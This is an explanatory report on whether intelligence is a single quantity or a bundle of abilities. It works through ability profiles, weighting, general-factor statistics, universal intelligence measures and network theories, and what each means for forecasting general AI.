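# Is intelligence one quantity or many abilities, and what does the answer mean for predicting general AI?

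## What it takes to rank minds on one scale

Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether intelligence is one quantity or a collection of separate abilities. Researchers in animal behaviour and artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the same argument. It matters for forecasts about AI because much of the public discussion assumes that very different kinds of minds can be ranked on one scale, as when people predict that machines will reach human-level intelligence and then pass it.

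A familiar drawing places minds on one line. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a horizontal scale and left a long empty stretch to their right. In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI moving along this scale, in a passage reproduced in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015). AI climbs over many years from zero to the level of a mouse, over many more to that of a chimpanzee, then to that of the village idiot, and a few moments later it is beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

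Anyone who ranks minds on one scale assumes that any two minds can be compared, so that one is higher or they are level. Anyone who uses the scale to forecast, as Bostrom did, also assumes that the distances along it are meaningful. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model. They point out that "linear" describes the ranking and not the speed of progress, so even a prediction of explosive growth in intelligence needs an axis on which intelligence can grow. They also grant that an AI could match a person's overall level under this model without resembling a person, because its strengths at some tasks could balance its weaknesses at others, much as hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. They object that intelligence has no well-defined equivalent of that mark.

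### Profiles and dominance

The alternative to a single number is an ability profile, which lists how well a person, animal or AI system does on each of several abilities. The table shows invented profiles for three minds, with each ability scored from 0 to 100, and two kinds of average for each mind's scores.

| | Person | AI system | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 60 | 95 | 20 |
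| Arithmetic | 60 | 90 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Following an argument | 60 | 85 | 10 |
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 70 | 18.75 |
| Average with weight 0.7 on handling objects, 0.1 on each other ability | 60 | 34 | 31.5 |

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. The person dominates the chimpanzee, and this ranking doesn't depend on which ability matters most. The AI system scores higher than the person on three abilities but much lower on handling objects, where it also scores below the chimpanzee. It therefore doesn't dominate either of them, and neither of them dominates it.

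In a full ranking, any two minds are either tied or one is above the other. Dominance gives only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. Being unranked is different from being tied. If two minds were tied, one extra point on every ability would put either of them ahead, but the AI system in the table could gain a point on every ability and still not be comparable with either of its rivals.

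Dominance also depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding abilities can end one mind's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance between minds that were already incomparable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. If the list includes that ability, no person dominates a bat.

For AI, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a list of ten faculties for practical use in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The faculties include perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would score a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper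 secondary education. Comparing AI systems with each other may be easier than comparing them with people, since the systems in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) had profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall levels.

### Who sets the weights

To turn a partial ranking into a full one, somebody has to weight the abilities. With equal weights, the AI system in the table beats the person by 70 to 60. With a weight of 0.7 on handling objects and 0.1 on each of the others, it loses by 34 to 60. If the other three abilities share the remaining weight equally, the person overtakes the AI system when the weight on handling objects rises above 0.375, and the chimpanzee does too above about 0.72. No set of weights puts the chimpanzee above the person, and one mind in effect dominates another when all possible weightings agree on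 their order.

The same thing happens on real leaderboards. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 language models (AI systems that produce text) by their average score on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six scores. The top model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the top model changed in 12 percent of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

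Chilson and Schwitzgebel turn this into a general argument. Suppose someone sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights the types and computes that a system has intelligence 3.56. Someone else could always build another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. Formal theories also require a choice of weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence multiplies an agent's performance in each environment in a given class by a weight, then adds up the results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats this measure as a clear case of single-scale thinking.

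The argument is strong against ranking intelligence as such, but weaker against ranking it for a purpose. A company that wants a warehouse robot has good reason to put most of the weight on handling objects, while a forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate software development has equally good reason to give that skill very little weight. Neither can supply a ranking that holds for both of them.

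### Order without distance

An ordinal scale shows only which of two things is higher, like the placings in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Most ability scores look like interval measurements but are closer to ordinal ones.

A test score depends partly on which problems the designers include. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but it is not halfway to automating mathematics. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a broad improvement or a single new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. If the designers had included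 more or fewer problems of that kind, the gain would have been larger or smaller. Even within one subject, two models may have no clear order, because each does better on different problems. Vaintrob describes two of Google's Gemini 3 models, one of which solved about 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest tier, while the other solved 60 percent of the ordinary problems and about 5 percent of the hardest tier.

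The spacing of Yudkowsky's line has the same weakness. He recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. They agreed on the order of the minds and disagreed only about the gaps. Yudkowsky put Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. But this spacing reflects differences in brain design, and a small difference in design might make a large difference in what a mind can do. Bostrom's "few moments" between the village idiot and Witten depend on the same choice of spacing.

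Statistical methods can give the gaps between scores to more decimal places, but the gaps then depend on the method's assumptions. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis discusses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. An early version put the jump between OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later jump less impressive. The index's creators suggested several reasons, including sparse data on the older models. Lewis argues that the intervals are largely artefacts of the statistical model that produced them, so nobody should expect them to track impressiveness or anything else.

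This also affects averages. Suppose a new test of handling objects gives the AI system 0 instead of 10, the chimpanzee 70 instead of 40 and the person 100 instead of 60. The order on this test is the same as before, but with equal weights the person now averages 70 and the AI system 67.5, so the winner has changed even though the weights and the minds have not. Dominance isn't affected by such rescaling because it depends only on order.

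Ordinal scores are still useful. Lewis notes that people can often roughly order the gaps between things as well as the things themselves: the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. He adds that averages of IQ scores mostly give sensible answers, because common statistical methods tolerate a scale with moderately unequal steps. But a claim about rates, such as that AI progress has doubled in speed, requires equal steps.

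### Correlation and the general factor

How much the choice of weights matters depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 they have no linear relation, and below 0 a high score on one tends to go with a low score on the other. If all abilities correlated perfectly, every set of weights would produce the same ranking, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights would matter little in practice.

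The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the individuals tested. Psychologists have repeatedly found it in people. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises what many test scores have in common, and psychologists call it g when the individuals belong to a single species. Because a general factor describes differences within a group, a single mind examined alone doesn't have one.

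A common way to extract such a dimension is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales each of k tests to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that the total variance is k, and then looks for the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the total as possible. This is the first component. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best combination weights all tests equally. The plain sum of the scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r, made up of the k variances and the k(k − 1) terms for pairs. Dividing by k, which keeps the squared weights adding up to 1, leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. As a share of the total variance k, the first component therefore captures

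(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If three tests all correlate at 0.5, one factor explains 67 percent of their variance. If they don't correlate, one factor still explains 33 percent, because the variance is spread equally across three directions. Ten tests that correlate at about 0.26 also give 33 percent. A report that one factor "explains a third of the variance" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of tests.

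Sha and Zhao found that the first component captured 75.6 percent of the variance on the six-benchmark leaderboard, compared with the 17 percent expected from six uncorrelated scores of equal spread. Yet first place on the same leaderboard changed in 38 percent of the random weightings. A strong general factor can therefore sort thousands of systems into roughly better and worse without identifying the best one.

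A positive manifold also does not make most minds comparable by dominance. If abilities are uncorrelated, the chance that one of two individuals chosen at random from a group dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k for k abilities, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to 2/(k + 1), which is one in two for three abilities but only two in eleven for ten.

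Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is correct for each faculty separately, but not necessarily for whole people, since someone who is below the median in memory may be well above it in reasoning. A system just above the median on every faculty would outscore half the sample on all ten only if the faculties correlated perfectly. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, it would outscore about one person in eleven on all ten, and with no correlation, about one in a thousand. The problem is much smaller for their most demanding profile, the 99th percentile on every faculty, because such a system would outscore about 90 percent of people on all ten even if the faculties were unrelated.

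### Three questions that people run together

Whether abilities correlate has to be measured, and the answer can change with the group of models tested. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a selection of 188 that favoured well-known ones. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, although the correlation in the smaller group stayed negative after they adjusted for size.

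A general factor does not show that the correlations have a single cause, because the first component can look the same with or without one. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early in the twentieth century that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability. If the mind consists of many small independent units and each test draws on some of them, tests will correlate because the sets of units they draw on overlap. In language models, more training data and computing power could raise every score at once even if no single inner faculty is responsible.

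A threshold of generality would be a point past which a mind can take on a vastly wider range of problems. How strongly abilities correlate doesn't determine whether such a point exists. Perfectly correlated abilities could all improve gradually without reaching one, while among weakly correlated abilities, a single one could greatly widen the range once it passed a certain level. The essay *General intelligence* treats general intelligence as cognition significantly more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's, and warns that a mind designed differently from ours could have this breadth without performing at human levels.

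There are three main positions on these questions, though many researchers stand somewhere in between. On the single-quantity view, which Oldenburg and colleagues call intelligence realism, intelligence is one universal capacity that different minds have to different degrees. On the bundle view, which they call intelligence pluralism, it is a collection of diverse capacities that no single measure can capture. On the threshold view, there are many abilities, but a mind with enough of a decisive one, or with the right combination, can acquire most of the others.

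## The case for one underlying quantity

The best evidence for treating intelligence as one number comes from studies of people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in school subjects that seem to have little in common, and found that they all correlated positively. Classics correlated with French at 0.83 and with mathematics at 0.70. Even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated with classics at 0.66. Spearman proposed that every mental task draws on one general ability and on an ability specific to that task.

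A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two subjects have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, English has a loading of 0.80 and pitch discrimination has a loading of 0.67. Their product is 0.54, which matches the correlation he found. For pitch discrimination and music, the product is 0.43 and the observed correlation is 0.40. The six subjects' loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

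In larger collections of tests, some pairs correlated more strongly than g alone could explain, so psychologists added abilities between g and the individual tests. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human cognitive abilities* (1993) and arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as memory in the middle and g at the top. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* applied newer methods to a selection of his data sets and concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad abilities from most of them. Almost none of these abilities added much information beyond g.

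Hundreds of studies have found that g, the general factor, accounts for around 40 percent of the variance in scores on diverse sets of tests, according to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give a range of 40 to 60 percent. The figure depends partly on the method. Using four tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports 55 percent for the first principal component but 40 percent for the general factor. The first principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test, while the general factor includes only variance the tests share. Four tests that all correlated at 0.4 would give the same two figures.

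When g explains 40 percent of the variance in test scores, a typical test correlates with g at about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who is above average in g has about a 72 percent chance of being above average on any one such test. That is much higher than the 50 percent expected by chance, but a person's scores can still vary considerably from test to test.

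Psychologists who test a broad range of abilities will rank people in much the same order, whichever tests they pick, so an overall score for intelligence depends little on somebody's choice of tests and weights. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed the scores of 436 adults on three batteries, containing 42 tests in total, which different groups of psychologists had designed with different ideas of what intelligence includes. The g factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The statistical model removes measurement noise from these estimated factors, so people's actual totals would agree less closely. The batteries also overlapped in content (all three had a vocabulary test, for example), and a battery made up mostly of visual puzzles could still give a g that leaned towards visual ability.

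g also predicts things outside the testing room. Conway and colleagues list academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. In the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, the subtests with higher loadings on g generally predict school grades better, as *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports. Differences between people stay quite stable from later childhood onwards. Twin, family and adoption studies, which *What genome-wide association studies reveal* summarises, put the heritability of g in adults (the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences) at about 50 to 70 percent. Anyone who had to guess how strangers would do on a wide mix of unfamiliar mental tasks, and could learn only one thing about each of them beforehand, would do well to ask for g.

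### One number for any possible agent

g places people relative to other people, so it has no place for a chimpanzee or a machine. The measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) applies to any agent at all. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula:

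Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. Chess is one environment, and a game that pays a coin for each correct guess is another.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The maximum is 1.
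- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep to this maximum.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of K(μ). A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. A specialist that earned the full reward in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would therefore score about a hundredth as much as an agent that earned only a tenth of the reward in a single 10-bit environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned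 reward. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, is at the top of the scale.

The formula gives one number because it fixes a weight for every environment in advance, so nobody has to decide whether arithmetic matters more than handling objects. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add 2", which gives 10 next, but it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58, and examiners accept only 10. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

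A more damaging objection is that a program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program. But a 30-bit translation program can still change a weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

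Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which one particular first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action brings full reward forever. The action that leads to no reward is the one AIXI would take first, and they construct a set of weights that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible under the old weights, then scores close to 0, while agents that begin with any other action score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of machine.

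These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural ones. A rule that allows only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine still requires someone to choose the standard machine. Dominance needs no weights, but it can't rank the agents, so the whole ranking comes from the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes departures from them.

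The definition is also hard to turn into a working test because no program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A single scale for all possible minds is coherent, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice can determine which mind ranks highest.

### The human range as a narrow band

Yudkowsky and Bostrom place all humans within a narrow range on a long scale of intelligence. They base this more on the similarity of human brains than on any formula. The range looks wide because people mostly compare themselves with other people. If this view is right, an AI system that improves steadily will pass through the human range quickly.

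How quickly a system crosses the band from the village idiot to Einstein depends on the band's width. Suppose a system takes 20 years to climb from the level of a mouse to that of the village idiot, then continues at the same pace. If the band is a fiftieth of that distance, the system crosses it in under five months. If Hofstadter was right that Einstein belongs far to the right, and the band is half that distance, the crossing takes ten years.

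IQ scores can't show whether human intelligence falls within a narrow band. Fifteen IQ points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. This is true whether the spread is large or tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Testing the narrow-band claim requires a measure from outside the human population, and the evidence on human evolution bears on how well brain design can serve as one.

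A more modest argument is that a single unit can measure intelligence within a group of similar systems. Dollars, for comparison, measure wealth fairly well within one country at one time, though they miss things such as social connections and work poorly across centuries. Computing power could play the same role for language models that share a basic design and similar training methods, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Within the genus *Homo*, the number of neurons may likewise serve as a rough unit. Objections to a universal scale do not apply to this argument, because it does not rank people, elephants and chatbots together.

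Computing power has a true zero and equal steps, which ability scores lack. But it measures what goes into a model, and doubling the calculations does not double the model's ability. The unit also loses its meaning when methods change. A small, well-tuned model can compete in users' ratings with one that took roughly a hundred times as much computing power to train. In early chatbots, more than 99.9 percent of the training calculations went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more computing power into later stages of training and into longer reasoning before each answer, so a single total is now a poorer guide. For forecasting, this unit works best over short periods in which methods stay much the same.

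### Correlation without a common cause

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) separates two readings of g. On the first reading, one property of the brain raises or lowers all the scores, just as temperature moves all the thermometers in a set. Spearman called this property mental energy, and later researchers have suggested processing speed, working memory and brain size, but after a century none of these has won general acceptance. On the second reading, g only summarises the scores, just as an economic index summarises the performance of many companies without causing it, and something else has to explain why the scores correlate.

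In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed one such explanation, now known as sampling theory, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of small independent processes. Suppose there are nine of these processes, and their strengths vary by equal amounts from person to person. Each of three tests draws on six of them, and a person's score is the sum of those six strengths.

| | Processes 1–3 | Processes 4–6 | Processes 7–9 |
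|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary test | used | used | |
| Puzzle test | | used | used |
| Memory test | used | | used |

Each of the three tests involves six processes, and any two tests share three of them, so every pair correlates at 0.5. A single ability behind all three tests could produce the same correlations, but no process here is involved in all three.

If psychologists could build tests that each drew on a single process, the correlations between them would vanish according to sampling theory, but would remain if a common cause acted on every process. Nobody has run this experiment, because such tests seem impossible to make. The indirect evidence is mixed. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although on this theory they should draw on few processes. They added that repeating digits forwards and repeating them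 backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and his co-authors doubt that all of these findings are robust. Conway and colleagues criticize the theory because Thomson never specified what his processes were.

The theory of mutualism starts from growth. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, took their model from ecology, where species in a lake can help each other to thrive. In a child, a larger vocabulary may help with reasoning, and better reasoning may help the child to work out what new words mean. The growth of ability i follows the equation

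dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i, where the sum runs over every other ability j.

The left side is the speed at which x_i, the current level of ability i, is changing. On the right, a_i sets the pace of growth, and K_i (unrelated to the K of Legg and Hutter) is the level at which the ability would stop growing without help from other abilities, because of limits such as the size of the brain systems behind it. The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then slows to a stop as x_i approaches K_i. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and M_ij is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i.

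Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's 16 limits independently, around an average of 3, and set every M_ij to 0.05. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen abilities, so an average ability ends up at 12 instead of 3. Solving the 16 equations together gives a final level of

x_i = (K_i + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05.

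The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, which makes the abilities correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis of the simulated scores finds one dominant factor, although the model contains no general ability. When the researchers set the help to zero, the correlations disappeared. In this example, if M_ij rises above 1/15 (about 0.067), the abilities grow without limit, which does not happen in people.

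In this model, one person may have a high g because of excellent memory and another because of a gift for language. If the model is right, researchers will keep failing to find a single biological property that matches g, as they have so far. But that failure is weak evidence. Test scores from adults at one moment can't decide the issue either, because a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a single-factor model. The two theories differ over development, since mutualism predicts that a person who is strong in one ability will later gain more in others.

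Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with better vocabularies at the first session gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A model in which each ability helped the other fitted the data better than one in which g drove both, and better than one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result with 227 children aged six to eight.

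Such gains may be statistical artefacts. If two teenagers have the same reasoning score at the first session but one has a much better vocabulary, that teenager has probably underperformed on the reasoning test and will tend to do better next time. This is true if the two abilities correlate for any reason, whether or not vocabulary helps reasoning. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, examined a similar claim from a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. One ability appeared to boost the other only in the model that the original study had used, and a model with no direct effects between the abilities also fitted very well. They have raised the same doubt about the 2017 result.

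Evidence from schooling is also hard to reconcile with mutualism. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* found lasting associations between education and specific skills, even after allowing for childhood ability. If abilities strongly supported each other, gains in a few skills should have spread to the rest. The finding is equally hard to reconcile with the view that school works by raising g. However, the study measured g almost 60 years after people left education, and a general gain could have faded by then. Training experiments would be a better test. They often find only weak transfer from one ability to another, but mutualism needs only weak support between abilities to explain why they correlate.

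Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory adds detail that Thomson left out. Kovacs and Conway (2019) start from two findings about fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. It is statistically almost indistinguishable from g, and it predicts the other abilities better than any of them predicts the rest. They attribute this to executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or blocking out distractions. Many different tests draw on some of these processes, and each test also draws on more specialised ones, such as verbal or spatial processes. No single process is used in every test item.

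In the mathematical version of the theory, a person's chance of solving an item is the product of separate chances, one for each domain that the item requires:

P = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_D.

Each of these chances rises along an S-shaped curve as the person's strength in that domain increases relative to the item's difficulty. Strengths within a domain add up, so a good spatial process can make up for a poor one. The chances for different domains are multiplied together, so strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 50 percent chance of meeting a puzzle's demands on attention can't do better than 50 percent overall, even with perfect spatial skills. Attention is then a bottleneck ability, a weak ability that limits what a person or an AI system can achieve however strong the others are.

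Process overlap predicts that abilities will correlate more strongly among people with low scores, because poor attention lowers all their results, while people with good attention differ mainly in their specialised strengths. Psychologists have reported this pattern, which they call ability differentiation. A single cause that had the same effect at every level of ability would produce equally strong correlations at every level. But mutualism can also explain the pattern, so it does not favour process overlap over mutualism.

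There is little direct evidence for the executive processes. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in tasks that require people to suppress a response, switch between tasks or clear items from memory. The general factors that showed a moderate link reflected overall processing speed, which is closer to the single quantity the theory was meant to replace. Conway and colleagues reanalysed three data sets and found a mismatch between their simulated model and a leading model of executive functions. They attribute most of the mismatch to the methods of earlier studies, and concede that the theory does not yet specify what the executive processes are.

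Van der Maas and colleagues suggest in their 2017 review that all of these mechanisms may work together. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting how a person will do, because g is equally useful as a cause or as a summary, but it matters a great deal for building general intelligence. If g is a single process, an engineer could raise every ability at once by reproducing and strengthening that process in a machine, whereas there is no such process to reproduce if g arises from overlap or mutual reinforcement.

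### What people have in common

An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to g, however much people depend on it, because g is derived from the correlations between test scores. Similarly, if every car in a race has the same engine, the engines explain none of the difference in lap times, even though every car needs one to move. If everyone's score on every test went up by 50 points, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would g.

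Researchers often confuse the question of why people differ with the question of how each person's mind works. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the theory of general intelligence interprets a statistic about differences between people as something at work inside each of them. Van der Maas and his co-authors note that psychologists could explain perfectly how people do arithmetic without knowing why some do it better than others. The reverse also holds, and they conclude that g gives no clue to how the mind is built or develops.

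Almost all adults can hold a conversation, recognise a friend from behind and clear a table without breaking anything. IQ tests measure such abilities little or not at all, because tasks that nearly everyone can do reveal little about how people differ. A machine would still need these abilities to match people, and the evidence for g, though strong, doesn't show whether machines will acquire them together.

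## The case for a bundle of separate abilities

On the bundle view, a machine's abilities have no common source, so they may not develop together. A machine could surpass everyone at some tasks decades before it managed others. The philosophers and AI researchers who defend this view usually use it to dispute the common prediction that narrow AI systems will broaden until they reach human level and then become superintelligent, meaning far better than people in almost every domain.

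### Human level as a yardstick

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin with the middle stage of this story, human-level intelligence. They argue that the standard for it keeps shifting because people drop a test once machines pass it. Chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. The standard is also vague, because there is no agreed way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. A formula could give a low total to any system with a serious gap, however strong the system was elsewhere, but someone would still have to decide which gaps were serious. Finally, the standard is human-centred. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling. Humans also lack many abilities. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea.

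Some of these complaints matter less to a forecaster than others. A fixed list of faculties with scores from a sample of adults, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose, doesn't shift when machines improve. A human-centred standard is a fault in a theory of intelligence, but forecasting when machines will do the work that people do now requires one. The vagueness is harder to remove, because it comes from the choice of weights.

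Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is a single, real thing. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to treat it as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of the definition of intelligence would exclude much of what human minds do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because language models already score above the human average on them without having a person's range of abilities. A person's IQ score is informative because it correlates with their other abilities, but a machine's abilities may not correlate in the same way.

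Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". By their definition, a mind is strange to the extent that it differs from ours in what it gets right and wrong or in how it works inside. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier then gives it an absurd label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a system's overall ability can't be judged from one bizarre mistake or one excellent score.

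The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Such a system would have to be made worse at some tasks before it could pass for a normal human. AI could therefore become superhuman in many ways without going through a humanlike phase, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign could miss the change.

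Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that savant systems are much more likely than a general superintelligence. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines and people have different architectures. This is the weakest step in their case. Different architectures are a reason to expect uneven gaps between machines and people, but not to expect some gaps to stay in people's favour as machines improve. Calculators work nothing like brains, yet people have no advantage over them in arithmetic. According to Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an economics blog post from July 2026, people's remaining advantages over machines in mental tasks tend to disappear almost as fast as anyone identifies them.

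### Ranking without agreed weights

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed people above fish and insects. Every living species has evolved for the same three billion years, so a more accurate diagram puts them all on the rim of a circle. Kelly argues that minds vary in the same way, and gives the example of squirrels, which can remember where they left thousands of acorns.

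*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), answers him with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting. The post's author is much worse than every major-league centre fielder at each of these, so "better at centre field" has a clear meaning even though the job takes several skills. (A parody about "supersized machines" makes a similar point about size.) Likewise, a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, and it could do so without being humanlike or unlimited.

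The baseball players dominate the author, but dominance is rare when the list of abilities is long. A useful ranking doesn't require it. Suppose people disagree about the right weights but agree that some weightings are unreasonable. One mind then ranks above another if it has the higher total under every reasonable weighting. This rule ranks every pair of minds if only one weighting is reasonable and amounts to dominance if all weightings are, but most real disputes fall between these extremes.

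In the invented profiles from the start of this report, the AI system beats the person by 35 points on recall, 30 on arithmetic and 25 on following an argument, and loses by 50 on handling objects. If handling objects has weight w, the AI system's lead is at least

25(1 − w) − 50w,

which is the lead it has when all the remaining weight goes to its narrowest win. This is positive whenever w is below one third. People who all give handling objects less than a third of the weight will therefore agree that the AI system ranks higher, even if they divide the rest of the weight in completely different ways.

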